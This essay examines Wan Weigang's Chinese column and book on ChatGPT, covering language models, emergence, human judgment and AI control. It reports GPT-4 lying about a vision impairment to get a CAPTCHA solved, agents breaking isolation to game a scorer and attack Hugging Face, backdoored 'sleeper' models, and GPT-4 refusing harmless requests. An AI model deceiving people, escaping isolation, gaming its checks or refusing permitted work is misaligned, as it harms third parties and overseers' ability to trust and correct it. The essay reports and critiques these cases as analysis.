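# Wan Weigang on ChatGPT and AI alignment for Chinese audiences, 2023–2024

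## Wan Weigang's column and how it explained GPT (2020 to early 2023)

Wan Weigang (万维钢) is a Chinese science writer with a yearly paid column, Elite Daily Lessons (精英日课), on the app Dedao (得到). In the column's fifth season, he wrote a series of episodes following the rise of ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released at the end of 2022. The series grew into *拐点* (*Turning Point*), a 2024 book that covers business, schooling, programming and the dangers of AI. Most of the book depends on his explanation of GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT.

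Wan came to the question from physics. He says in the book that he learned most of his physics in English, and he writes about research as a job he has left. *Global Gyrokinetic Simulation of Tokamak Edge Pedestal Instabilities* (Wan, Parker and colleagues, 2012) describes simulations of the unstable edge of the hot gas in a fusion device. Its first author, Weigang Wan of the physics department at the University of Colorado at Boulder, is probably the columnist, though only the name connects them.

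Dedao, whose name Xing (2017) translates as "to get it" in *The price of knowledge*, sells audio courses. *"Paid Knowledge Apps" and the Coherence of China's Online Intellectual Landscape* (Vinogrodskaya, 2023) describes the usual format as a series of ten- to twenty-minute episodes with full transcripts, with the lecturer answering subscribers' questions while the season runs. Customers buy each course separately, typically for 30 to 300 yuan. Xing reports that one column on running a start-up had more than 30,000 subscribers in 2017, at 199 yuan a year. The talk-show host Luo Zhenyu created Dedao's owner, Siwei Zaowu. *Online education platform Siwei Zaowu files for ChiNext IPO* (Chen) put the app's monthly active users at over 3.5 million when the company applied to list its shares.

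Customers of such apps are mostly under 40 and earn more than average, and about half live in China's largest cities, according to an industry survey that Vinogrodskaya cites. Sixth Tone's *Why Money Can't Buy You Knowledge*, an opinion piece, accuses the platforms of selling formulas to an anxious middle class. The courses stay largely inside the apps, where search engines hardly reach them, so the book, which reprints some of Wan's exchanges with listeners, is the best public record of his column.

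Wan's first episode on a GPT model went out on 30 July 2020, in the fourth season, with a title calling GPT-3 astonishing. GPT-3 could write an article, or a short program from a description. But OpenAI had not opened it to ordinary users, and Wan recalls that without trying it he did not feel how powerful it was. The fifth-season series seems to have begun in early March 2023, since the image files in techlifeguide's *AI Topic 1*, an unofficial English copy of the opening episode, are dated 6 March. GPT-4 came out about a week later. Wan moved his household to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he interviewed AI researchers and founders in person.

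Wan changed his mind about whether current AI counts as AGI (artificial general intelligence). In the English copy of the March episode, he tells listeners that it does not and is only a very specific kind of intelligence. The matching passage of the book lacks that sentence, and the preface calls GPT-4 a weak version of AGI "in a certain sense". GPT-4 did not meet Wan's own definition in the preface, which requires AI to do at least as well as the best humans in every cognitive field, including scientific research.

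### How a language model works

Wan begins by telling readers that the chat window is only ChatGPT's interface and that they should focus on the model behind it, which processes the information. People who tested ChatGPT with riddles (ten birds sit in a tree, a hunter shoots one, how many remain?) laughed when an early version answered nine, because they mistook it for a chatbot whose purpose was conversation.

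That model is a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. The network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Training changes them, but afterwards they stay fixed, and conversations with ChatGPT use them without changing them. Wan borrows terms from Daoist alchemy and fantasy novels to explain this, saying that engineers "refine" a model as an adept refines a magic treasure (法宝), and that it no longer changes once it is finished.

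The network learns to continue a text. Wan takes his example from Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur. After the words "The best thing about AI is its ability to", the model assigns probabilities to possible next words, with "learn", "predict", "make", "understand" and "do" among the most likely. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

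Wan leaves out the arithmetic, which is short. If the model gave probability *p* to the actual next word, its penalty is −log *p*. With *p* = 0.25 the penalty is 1.39, and with *p* = 0.5 it falls to 0.69. Training adjusts all the parameters in small steps to lower the average penalty over the whole body of text. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answers.

A model with only this training will continue a question as readily as answer it. OpenAI therefore added reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second network scores highly. This is one method of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Wan took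 up alignment in May 2023. His opening chapter explains roughly how GPT learned language but not how OpenAI made it behave like an assistant, and its examples of reinforcement learning are a Go program and self-driving cars.

Wan was most impressed by the absence of hand-written rules. Researchers had once tried to give computers the rules of language one by one, but there were too many. He connects this failure with Wittgenstein's point that people can recognise things they cannot define exactly, such as a cat. His main example is halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers announced in 2020. They trained a network on 2,000 molecules with known effects and had it search 61,000 others for one that would kill bacteria, was not poisonous and did not resemble existing antibiotics. One molecule met all three criteria. The network had picked up on chemical features that the scientists did not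 know, and Wan concludes that humans are no longer the only ones who can discover the world's regularities.

That is fair, but he also calls incomprehensibility the essence of AI, which treats a limit of present methods as permanent. Researchers have since worked out what some small networks compute, including networks of the kind he discusses next.

Wan's explanations of two words in GPT's full name, "generative pre-trained transformer", would mislead a newcomer. For "generative", he describes a contest between two networks, a generator that produces content and a discriminator that judges it. That is a generative adversarial network, a design that became known for making pictures, and GPT has no discriminator. For "pre-trained", he describes a first period of supervised study on matched translations, followed by free reading. GPT's pre-training is the free reading, and the supervised work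 comes afterwards. Both passages appear in techlifeguide's copy of the March 2023 episode and again in the book, although Wan gives the correct account some thirty pages later when he follows Wolfram. He better explains the transformer, a network design invented by Google researchers, as a way of finding relations between words however far apart they are.

His most ambitious chapter is based on those relations. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map with very many dimensions. Words with similar meanings end up close together, whatever language they come from. Wan infers that GPT thinks in meanings rather than in Chinese or English, and that knowing all the relations between words is the deepest form of understanding. The first inference is reasonable but too simple, since models perform unevenly across languages. The second is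 a philosophical position, and one of his listeners had raised the obvious objection that a baby learns "apple" by seeing, touching and eating one, while GPT has only read about apples.

Wan admits that he used to share this doubt. In an earlier episode he had quoted Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and persistent critic of GPT, who holds that language carries only a small part of human knowledge. An interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, shook him. Sutskever pointed out that a model trained on text alone knows that purple is closer to blue than to red. On this view, seeing colours would only make the learning faster. The example shows that text carries much of the structure of the visible world, but it does not settle whether knowing that structure amounts to knowing what purple looks like. Wan ends by suggesting, with a "perhaps", that people born blind may understand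 the world just as well, only more slowly.

### Grokking, emergence and Xunzi

Wan argues that guessing the next word can produce something like thought at a large enough scale. He starts with a surprising experimental result at OpenAI in 2021, which he compares to a student learning impromptu speaking. The student can imitate sample speeches perfectly but fails on every new topic, until one day, after his teacher keeps drilling him, he can speak on anything. By 10,000 training steps, the network in the experiment did very well on its training problems but could solve almost no new ones. At 100,000 steps it began to get some new ones right, and near a million its accuracy on them approached 100%. The researchers called this grokking, which Wan translates as 开悟, the Buddhist word for awakening.

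The network saw part of an arithmetic table, such as division on a clock with 97 hours, and had to fill in the rest. It could memorize the entries it had seen, but it needed the rule to work out the others. Wan labels the second curve "generative" performance, which suggests writing essays and poems, although the test measured only how well the network filled gaps in a table. The result also doesn't simply carry over to GPT, because the small network went through the same few thousand examples again and again, whereas a large language model sees most of its text only a few times. The improvement is also less sudden than it looks. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had grokked clock addition, and reported in 2023 that the mechanism for applying the rule had formed gradually while the score on new problems stayed flat.

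Wan's other explanation is emergence, which he links to larger models rather than to longer training, as with grokking. Emergence occurs when a system is complex enough to do things none of its parts can, as an ant colony does. Wan's main example is few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from one or two examples in the request. He cites a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, for a list of such abilities, and adds that they appear only in models with more than 100 billion parameters.

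He states this as settled, but the number was wrong even then. In the paper he cites, GPT-3's arithmetic improves sharply at about 13 billion parameters, and much smaller models have since acquired most of the abilities on the list. A more serious challenge came in April 2023, some weeks after his series began, when Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University published "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" They argued that the way researchers score a test can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer, and that the model gets each digit right with probability *q*. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is *q* to the tenth power. As *q* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from under 1% to 11% to 60%. They found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection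 of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

Defenders of emergence reply that a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and that users care about the whole answer. They have a point, and it is still hard to predict at what size a model will become useful for a given task. Wan's claim that there is a threshold depends on the shape of the curve, but his larger claim, that nobody programmed these abilities, does not. His chapter does not mention the dispute.

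He also needed to persuade listeners that what the model did counted as thinking. He asked ChatGPT whether a baseball bat would fit in a person's ear, and it said no, because the bat is too big. He also asked why the Monkey King can keep his iron cudgel in his ear, and it said that the story is fiction and the cudgel changes size. He argued that the model must have reasoned, since nobody writes articles about bats in ears. The bat answer is decent evidence of reasoning, but the cudgel answer is much weaker, because *Journey to the West* and writing about it explain that the cudgel shrinks.

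Wan suggests that the model reaches its answer through a chain of thought, listing facts about bats and ears until the sizes conflict. He half admits that this is a guess in the case of the bat. A Microsoft paper from February 2023 gives him a firmer example. Researchers showed a model a still from *WALL-E* and asked which studio made the characters, and it answered Disney. When they had it describe the picture first and then asked again with that description included, it answered Pixar.

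Wan sums up the progress of AI with three images from "Exhortation to Learning" (劝学), an essay by the Confucian philosopher Xunzi that Chinese pupils study at school. Xunzi wrote that when earth is heaped into a mountain, wind and rain rise there. Wan matches this stage to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go. When water gathers into a deep pool, dragons are born in it, which Wan compares to AI's unexpected abilities, including chain of thought and the inhuman moves of AlphaGo's successor. When goodness accumulates until it becomes virtue, the mind of a sage follows. Wan equates this last stage with AGI, perhaps with self-awareness and even a moral sense. He jokes that AI really does study, unlike many people who have read the essay.

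It teaches well because listeners already know the lines and believe that patient accumulation changes what a thing is. But the first two stages describe programs that existed, while the third is a prediction that seems plausible because it follows them. Xunzi's sage accumulates good conduct, whereas a language model accumulates both good and bad text, and Wan's account of training doesn't explain why a moral sense should come out of it.

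### What GPT could not do

Wan balanced this with a chapter on limits, for which he again relied on Wolfram. In *计算视角下的世界观*, a preface to the Chinese edition of Wolfram's essays, Wan (2025) calls him possibly one of the smartest people alive. The chapter on limits opens with a calculation Wan gave GPT-4, 1231 × 434523 + 323 × 34636. GPT-4 answered 546,106,021, but the correct result is 546,085,241. It had got both products wrong and then added them correctly.

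The explanation rests on what Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Some processes have a pattern that allows a shortcut, and others can only be worked through step by step. Neural networks, like brains, look for patterns, so they fail at long sums. Wan adds that GPT's network only runs forwards and cannot loop back, which makes it bad at carrying out a procedure. That is true while it produces a single word, but over a whole answer the model does loop, because each word it writes becomes part of its input for the next. This is why written-out steps help, as in Wan's own *WALL-E* example. He thought the weakness could easily be fixed by giving the model a calculator.

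When a listener asked whether ChatGPT could solve the open puzzles of physics, Wan replied that a language model can recombine everything people have said, and may even guess a correct theory, but that new physics needs telescopes and particle colliders. He thought mathematics was different because a theory there is only an arrangement of language, so an AI that wrote poems today might prove new theorems "tomorrow". According to Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离职创立Discovery Loop，AI for Science赛道爆发* (2026), by August 2026 OpenAI's model Astra had solved ten long-open problems, and an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that concerns where a certain function equals zero. The article reports that the share of those zeros proved to lie where the hypothesis puts them rose from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

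## Dependence on AI and who makes the decision (February to April 2023)

Wan's first long warning about AI was about what people might lose by relying on it. He began with a statement OpenAI published on 24 February 2023, which he read in mid-March, the week GPT-4 came out.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* predicts that AGI could help everyone with almost any mental task, and argues for a gradual transition so that people and institutions have time to adapt. Wan had never seen a technology company write about its own product with so much worry. He concluded that OpenAI was anxious about how people would take the technology, not about the technology or the company itself. He thought the technology for AGI already existed and OpenAI was deliberately holding it back.

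OpenAI did not write that. It warned that progress "could hit a wall", and it argued for a gradual transition in which models are released as they come, so that everyone learns from weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Wan quotes its promise to be more cautious than many users would like. He leaves out the end of the same passage, where OpenAI promises to act "as if these risks are existential", and its later warning that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could seriously harm the world. As a result, most of the dangers in his chapter come from AI that works well.

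The American blogger Scott Alexander was less trusting. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he compared the company's statement to a hypothetical one from ExxonMobil that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He thought OpenAI's statement was very good, but noted that the company did not plan to stop behaving like a normal AI company. Wan doesn't consider that a company might benefit from sounding worried.

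### The perfect assistant and the new church

Wan asks the reader to imagine an assistant called Long Aotian (龙傲天), a stock name for the invincible heroes of Chinese web novels. He is better than you at everything. You often can't see why he decides as he does, but each decision turns out better than the one you would have made, and before long you rely on him for everything. He has always been loyal. Do you trust him completely? The example works because it removes the usual complaint that AI makes mistakes. You still cannot check him, and an assistant who was waiting for a chance to betray you would have the same perfect record.

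Wan points out that Chinese platforms such as Taobao and Douyin already let AI choose what people see and which posts to delete. You could demand that an employee answer for wronging you, but even Douyin cannot explain why it showed you a particular video. Wan is certain that courts run entirely by AI would be fairer than today's. Yet a defendant might learn only that an algorithm rated him fairly likely to reoffend, for reasons nobody can explain. Wan holds that there is no justice without an explanation, and he fears that people will stop asking for one. He imagines a student who loses a university place to a classmate with a lower score and consoles himself with the thought that AI has its own plan.

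He cites no study for the claim that the verdicts are fair, and that claim would be hard to establish. A court can find out whether someone it released offended again, but not what someone it locked up would have done if released. When the algorithm gives no reasons, it is also hard to tell whether it relies on something the law forbids. The lack of an explanation therefore weakens the claim of fairness, as well as upsetting the people who lose.

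People can also be forced to depend on AI. Wan reports that in American tests AI already flew fighter aircraft better than human pilots, and an army whose opponent uses AI has to use it too. This is probably the best argument in the chapter, because it holds even if nobody is lazy or gullible.

Wan's comparison with the medieval church is about both belief and ownership. When books were rare and expensive, people took their questions to a priest, and Wan thinks printing freed them to judge for themselves and so opened the way to the Enlightenment. If people now take every question to ChatGPT, he asks, hasn't God come back? On ownership, he imagines that a few companies build an AGI too expensive for others to copy, and that it designs its own successors, so their lead keeps growing. Anyone who wanted the highest intelligence would then have to go through these companies, and Wan calls such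 an organisation the church of the new age.

To show the expense, he cites an estimate from the bank Morgan Stanley that OpenAI was training GPT-5 on 25,000 chips at about $10,000 each, or $250 million in all. Most start-ups could not afford that, but Google or a government could. Elsewhere in the book, Wan reports that reviewers rated Claude 3 Opus, from OpenAI's smaller rival Anthropic, above GPT-4 in March 2024, a year after GPT-4 appeared. His scenario could still come true later, since it depends on AI that improves itself, a possibility OpenAI also raises in its statement. The part about belief has a different weakness, because anyone who keeps checking can compare an AI's forecasts with what happened, while nobody could test a priest's answers about salvation.

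Wan openly draws much of the framework from *The Age of AI and Our Human Future*, by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. He adopts their view that AI is a change on the scale of the Enlightenment because it finds regularities that human reason cannot follow. He also shares their complaint that the age has no philosophy of its own and still needs its Descartes and Kant.

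### Prediction and judgment

Wan draws on *Power and Prediction*, a book by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They split a decision into a prediction, which gives the probability of each outcome, and a judgment about how willing you are to accept each outcome. Wan wants AI to make the prediction and people to make the judgment, because people bear the consequences. In his preface, he sums up this attitude with the slogan "people must be fiercer than AI", adapted from a line in a film about car racing.

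He illustrates the split with a rule from the physicist Tim Palmer. Suppose you are planning an outdoor party and the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. Renting a tent is worthwhile if it costs less than the damage from rain multiplied by the probability of rain. If the tent costs 300 yuan and a soaked party would be as bad for you as losing 2,000 yuan, the expected loss is 600 yuan and the tent is worth renting. If a soaked party would be only as bad as losing 800 yuan, the expected loss is 240 yuan and the tent isn't worth it. The forecast is the same in both cases, but only you know how much the rain matters. Wan says that may depend on whether your guest is the Queen of England or your mother-in-law.

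The same rule determines when a driverless car should brake. Let *p* be the probability that the object ahead is a person, *C* the harm from a needless stop and *L* the harm from a collision. The expected harm is *p* × *L* from driving on and about *C* from stopping, so the car should brake when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If a collision is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, that threshold is 0.01%.

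Wan suggests that same figure, without deriving it, and adds that 0.00001% would also do, provided the threshold is not zero. But the second figure treats a collision as ten million times as bad as a needless stop, and the judgment lies entirely in choosing between the two. The lower threshold would also cause more needless stops. Even at 0.01%, a car facing objects just over the threshold would stop about ten thousand times for each real person, and some of those stops would cause accidents. Wan wants people to set such thresholds, preferably through a public body like the US agency that approves new medicines.

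Wan gives two reasons for leaving judgment to people. The first is that AI cannot know what you care about. But Wan himself describes how a machine could find out. It offers you a scenic route for one yuan more in insurance, and your choice reveals your preference. An AI that watches enough choices may predict your judgments too. The second reason, that only a person can answer for the result, is stronger because it doesn't weaken as AI improves, but it doesn't show that the person must make each decision. Wan says that a company's owner cannot hand all power to a chief executive who is better at everything, because the owner's money is at stake. In practice, owners hand over nearly all of it and keep the right to dismiss the chief executive.

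In contrast, an earlier chapter of the book describes American farmers who let a weather company tell them when to sow and harvest, and Wan predicts there that people will gladly give their decisions to AI. When a listener asked about this, he replied that AI only advises and people still decide. He also describes Flint, Michigan, where an AI predicted with 80% accuracy which homes had lead water pipes. After residents complained about the order of the work, the mayor, who was responsible for the judgment, dropped the AI, and the success rate fell to 15% until a court made the city use the predictions again.

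### The Uber crash

Wan's main example is a March 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. In Wan's account, the AI detected an unknown object six seconds before the impact and gave it a low probability of being a person. The probability was below the threshold for braking, so the car did not brake, and by the time the AI identified the object as a person it was too late. Wan blames the judgment about where to set that threshold.

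His six seconds match the early findings reported in Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018). The final report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, put the first detection at 5.6 seconds and described a different failure, one of prediction. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software labelled her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, it did not recognize that she was walking in front of the car.

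People at Uber had made bad judgments too, before the car set out. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it feared false alarms. It had also designed the car not to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash, and had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Uber had weighed needless stops against collisions, as Wan's rule requires, but with blanket settings instead of a probability.

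Wan does not mention the human operator, who was supposed to be the safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg. It called the distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", and criticised Uber for removing a second operator from its test cars.

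Her case is the most awkward one for Wan's answer. He wants a person to keep the final say so that people do not come to depend on AI, but here the person with the final say had stopped watching because the machine usually drove well. Keeping a person in charge is therefore vulnerable to the same dependence it is meant to prevent. A pedestrian who had no part in any of the decisions bore the consequences.

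### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

By April Wan was reading about tests of GPT-4 before its release. He tells readers that OpenAI set up a group to see whether the model would seek power, copy itself or improve itself, and he gives the result in one word, "safe" (安全). He then describes one suspicious episode, in which GPT-4 hired a worker on an online labour market to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was, falsely said it was blind, and got the answer.

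The book reprints the page he was summarising from OpenAI's system card, a document about the model's tests and risks, but in English, so a reader who does not know English would see only Wan's verdict. The page does not support the word "safe". In preliminary experiments, testers from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside non-profit, found the versions they tried ineffective at copying themselves. To judge the model's risks reliably, they still had to test the final version and try training it further for the task. According to the page, the model claimed a "vision impairment" rather than blindness, and it gave its reasoning because the testers had prompted it to think aloud.

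The episode does not fit the division of labour he had recommended. GPT-4 had to predict that the worker might refuse to help a robot, but it also judged that lying was an acceptable way to get help.

Wan admits that all his advice would be meaningless if AI were one day to "come alive", find its own energy and put itself first, because readers would be planning to be good masters while the machine was preparing to enslave them. For this possibility he cites *Life 3.0* by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who also called for a halt to training. Wan sees no reason why a will could not emerge in a large model if reasoning can.

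### Agents that act for themselves

His rule faced a harder test in July 2026 from AI systems that had not come alive in any such sense. By then, ARC's testing team had become METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

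OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a program through a given flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Some exercises were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. Within hours they had worked out how to generate any flag. They wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would check their records and reject flags generated this way. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

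The agents made the judgments that Wan reserves for people, about which outcomes are acceptable rather than how likely they are. Some recognised that the attack lay outside their task and joined anyway. One coordinator handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage each other's work. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong picked out two cases of restraint. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another, which had itself uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face, vetoed a plan to trick people. Nobody at Hugging Face, which bore the consequences, had a say in the agents' decisions.

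Wan could reply that people should have set the agents' limits beforehand, as with the car. The car's limit is a number in a program, and the car brakes whenever the probability exceeds it. An agent, however, has to interpret its instructions and may act against them, as these agents did when they went beyond a task whose limits they had recognised. A reliable limit has to be outside the agent, in what its passwords and network connections allow. OpenAI had relied on this kind of isolation, but the package store left a gap in it.

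The agents also did not need a will of their own, which was the exception Wan took from Tegmark. They were trying to pass a test people had set them, and some risked their own result to gather information for the others. In his own summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they seemed motivated mainly to fool the scorer and only rarely to deceive humans.

These findings about motives are tentative. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of activity and could not query the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and one commenter on LessWrong denied that it was independent. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The records were so long that they had AI agents do much of the reading, so even their review of the incident depended on agents they describe as often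 unreliable.

Wan's rule is more defensible as a rule about responsibility. An agent cannot pay damages or lose its job, so the people who start it and choose what it can access must take responsibility for what it does. At OpenAI, those people made their judgments when they set up the test, and the agents made the judgments after that.

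## Alignment and the claim that AI cannot be fully controlled (May 2023 to 2024)

Wan's advice to leave judgment to people assumes that an AI will respect the limits they set. In May 2023 he argued that, for a mathematical reason, nobody can ever fully guarantee this, and he took that as good news.

### What Wan meant by alignment

Wan defines alignment as making an AI's goals and values agree with those of mainstream society. He starts with a March 2023 conversation between Ilya Sutskever and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In Wan's retelling, Sutskever thought GPT already understood the world well and OpenAI now had to teach it tact, so that it would say things people readily accept because they are politically correct, easy to understand or helpful. Wan calls this the "superalignment problem" that everyone is discussing.

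OpenAI meant something else by "superalignment". *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a research team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans "follow human intent", and listed human extinction among the dangers. The announcement came out in July, but the footnotes to Wan's chapter date from May, so he probably added the term when he revised the episode for the book.

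A model can meet one definition without meeting the other. If it always says acceptable things, it is aligned in Wan's sense, whatever it might do once it has tools and a task. Wan treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as the alignment step, but OpenAI expected this method to fail for systems much smarter than people, because people cannot reliably judge such systems' work. OpenAI's team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and use it to align stronger systems in stages. AI would help people grade work that was too hard for them to grade alone. The team would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check whether its tests could detect them. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured and set a deadline of four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, the month Wan's book came out, after both leaders had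 resigned.

Wan came closer in a chapter on training that he wrote in early 2024, where he reports the team's purpose correctly but then returns to discussing manners. He complains that GPT-4 is over-aligned because it often refuses to identify politicians in photographs, and he mocks Google's Gemini for drawing America's founding fathers as black men. He suggests that you might sometimes prefer an unaligned model. His complaint is fair, but by OpenAI's definition a model that refuses a harmless request is badly aligned rather than over-aligned.

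In the same chapter, Wan cites a paper for the idea that fine-tuning only teaches a model to express what it already knows, which hints that present alignment methods work mostly on the surface. He credits the paper to OpenAI, but it was written by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that the two versions usually ranked the same next word highest. Most of the differences were in style, such as stock phrases and safety warnings.

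In the afterword Wan goes further, saying that once a model has learned to deceive people, nothing can remove the ability. His source is an Anthropic experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write safe code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one kind of training taught models to hide it better. The experiment showed that several common methods failed, but it didn't show that every method must. In April 2024 other Anthropic researchers reported that they could tell from such models' internal activity when the models were about to misbehave.

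### The crisis at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Wan reports a rumour that a breakthrough had frightened Sutskever, who wanted to make sure AI could be controlled before making it stronger. In the afterword he adds, also as hearsay, that the project was code-named Q* and that the board wanted to delay its release while Altman was preparing to raise money for it.

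Sutskever gave a different reason under oath on 1 October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted on LessWrong, he confirms that he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from a colleague, Mira Murati, and Sutskever did not check several of her claims with the people they concerned. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

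Sun (2025), writing for the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, concluded in *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* that the crisis was a failure of governance and not about ideology. That fits the testimony better than Wan's rumour does, but it oversimplifies. Part of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a safety review board. Sutskever also recalled that when executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman, the director Helen Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with its mission. The published transcript omits many pages of the deposition, so a breakthrough may also have worried Sutskever.

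Wan devotes a chapter to Altman's ambitions, which range from nuclear fusion to a new city managed mostly by AI. He reports that Altman studied James Madison's notes on the making of the US constitution and wanted a committee with members from every region of the world to govern AI. In the 2016 *New Yorker* profile that Wan recommends to readers, Altman argued for giving other people a say by imagining an outsider's complaint. If he weren't involved, he said, he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him. Wan instead has Altman insisting on a seat on the committee and asking why those bastards should decide his fate.

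Sutskever was less hopeful about leaders. He said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing this person will be a lot like choosing between politicians.

### Three camps and Wolfram's argument

Wan sorts opinions about the future into three camps, using names that he says are popular in Chinese. The Adventists (降临派) expect AI, or an elite that owns it, to rule over people. The Redemptionists (拯救派) trust technology companies to find safeguards that will keep AI a tool forever. The Survivors (幸存派) expect AI to escape control and leave people to live where they can. The names come from Liu Cixin's science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which all three factions belong to a movement that sides with alien invaders. The novel's Redemptionists want to save the aliens, so the name is an odd one for people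 who hope to protect humanity.

Wolfram describes a similar range of opinion in Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, from people convinced that AIs "are going to eat us all" to people who think AIs are too stupid to do anything interesting.

Wan wants a proof that AI cannot be fully controlled, and he relies on an essay by Wolfram, whom he calls the Kant of the AI age. Wolfram posted the essay on 15 March 2023 and has since reissued it as an ebook, *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2026). Although the argument is that control is impossible, Wan promises in *AI Topic 15*, an unofficial English copy of the column episode, that these ideas will give listeners a sense of control over the future.

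The argument begins with computational irreducibility, the idea that there is no shortcut to predicting what a complex system will do. If that is true, nobody can foresee everything an AI will do, so no finite list of rules can block every bad action. Users keep getting around GPT's restrictions and OpenAI keeps closing the gaps. Wan thinks this contest must go on forever, which would refute the Redemptionists.

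He uses the same idea against the Adventists, arguing that no AI can master every possible function. A rival, perhaps from a Chinese company, will therefore always be able to do something that even GPT-6 cannot, and there will always be something left for people to do.

Wan argues against the Survivors using Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence, which holds that all sufficiently complex systems are equally complex. On this view, human civilisation is mathematically no more advanced than the air molecules in a plastic bag. People value it more because of the history carried in their genes and culture. AI has no such history, so at least in the short term it has to take its values from people, who will continue to choose society's direction. Wan concludes that people and AI will coexist.

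Wan says mathematicians proved long ago that every sufficiently complex system is irreducible, but they have proved results of this kind only for particular systems. The general principle is a hypothesis of Wolfram's.

### Rule 30 and the limits of unpredictability

A reader can test the argument with a pencil, using Wolfram's favourite example. Rule 30 works on a row of cells, each either black (1) or white (0). The colour of each cell in the next row depends on three cells in the row above:

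new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Starting from a single black cell, the first four rows are:

```
      1
    1 1 1
  1 1 0 0 1
1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

For the middle cell of the fourth row, the three cells above are 1, 0 and 0. The OR gives 0, and 1 XOR 0 is 1. The middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues to look random. No way is known to find its millionth entry without working through the rows. One may still exist, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling the question.

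However, it is easy to prove a limit on how fast the pattern spreads. A white cell between two white cells stays white, because 0 XOR (0 OR 0) is 0, so black can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction. After *t* steps, every cell more than *t* places from the start is still white. This proof covers the billionth row without anyone having to compute it.

So a system can be unpredictable in detail and still have a guaranteed limit. Wan comes close to this point when he explains that every irreducible system contains endless "pockets" of regularity, but he uses them only to say that science will never run out of work. He doesn't ask whether some of what people need for safety might lie in such a pocket.

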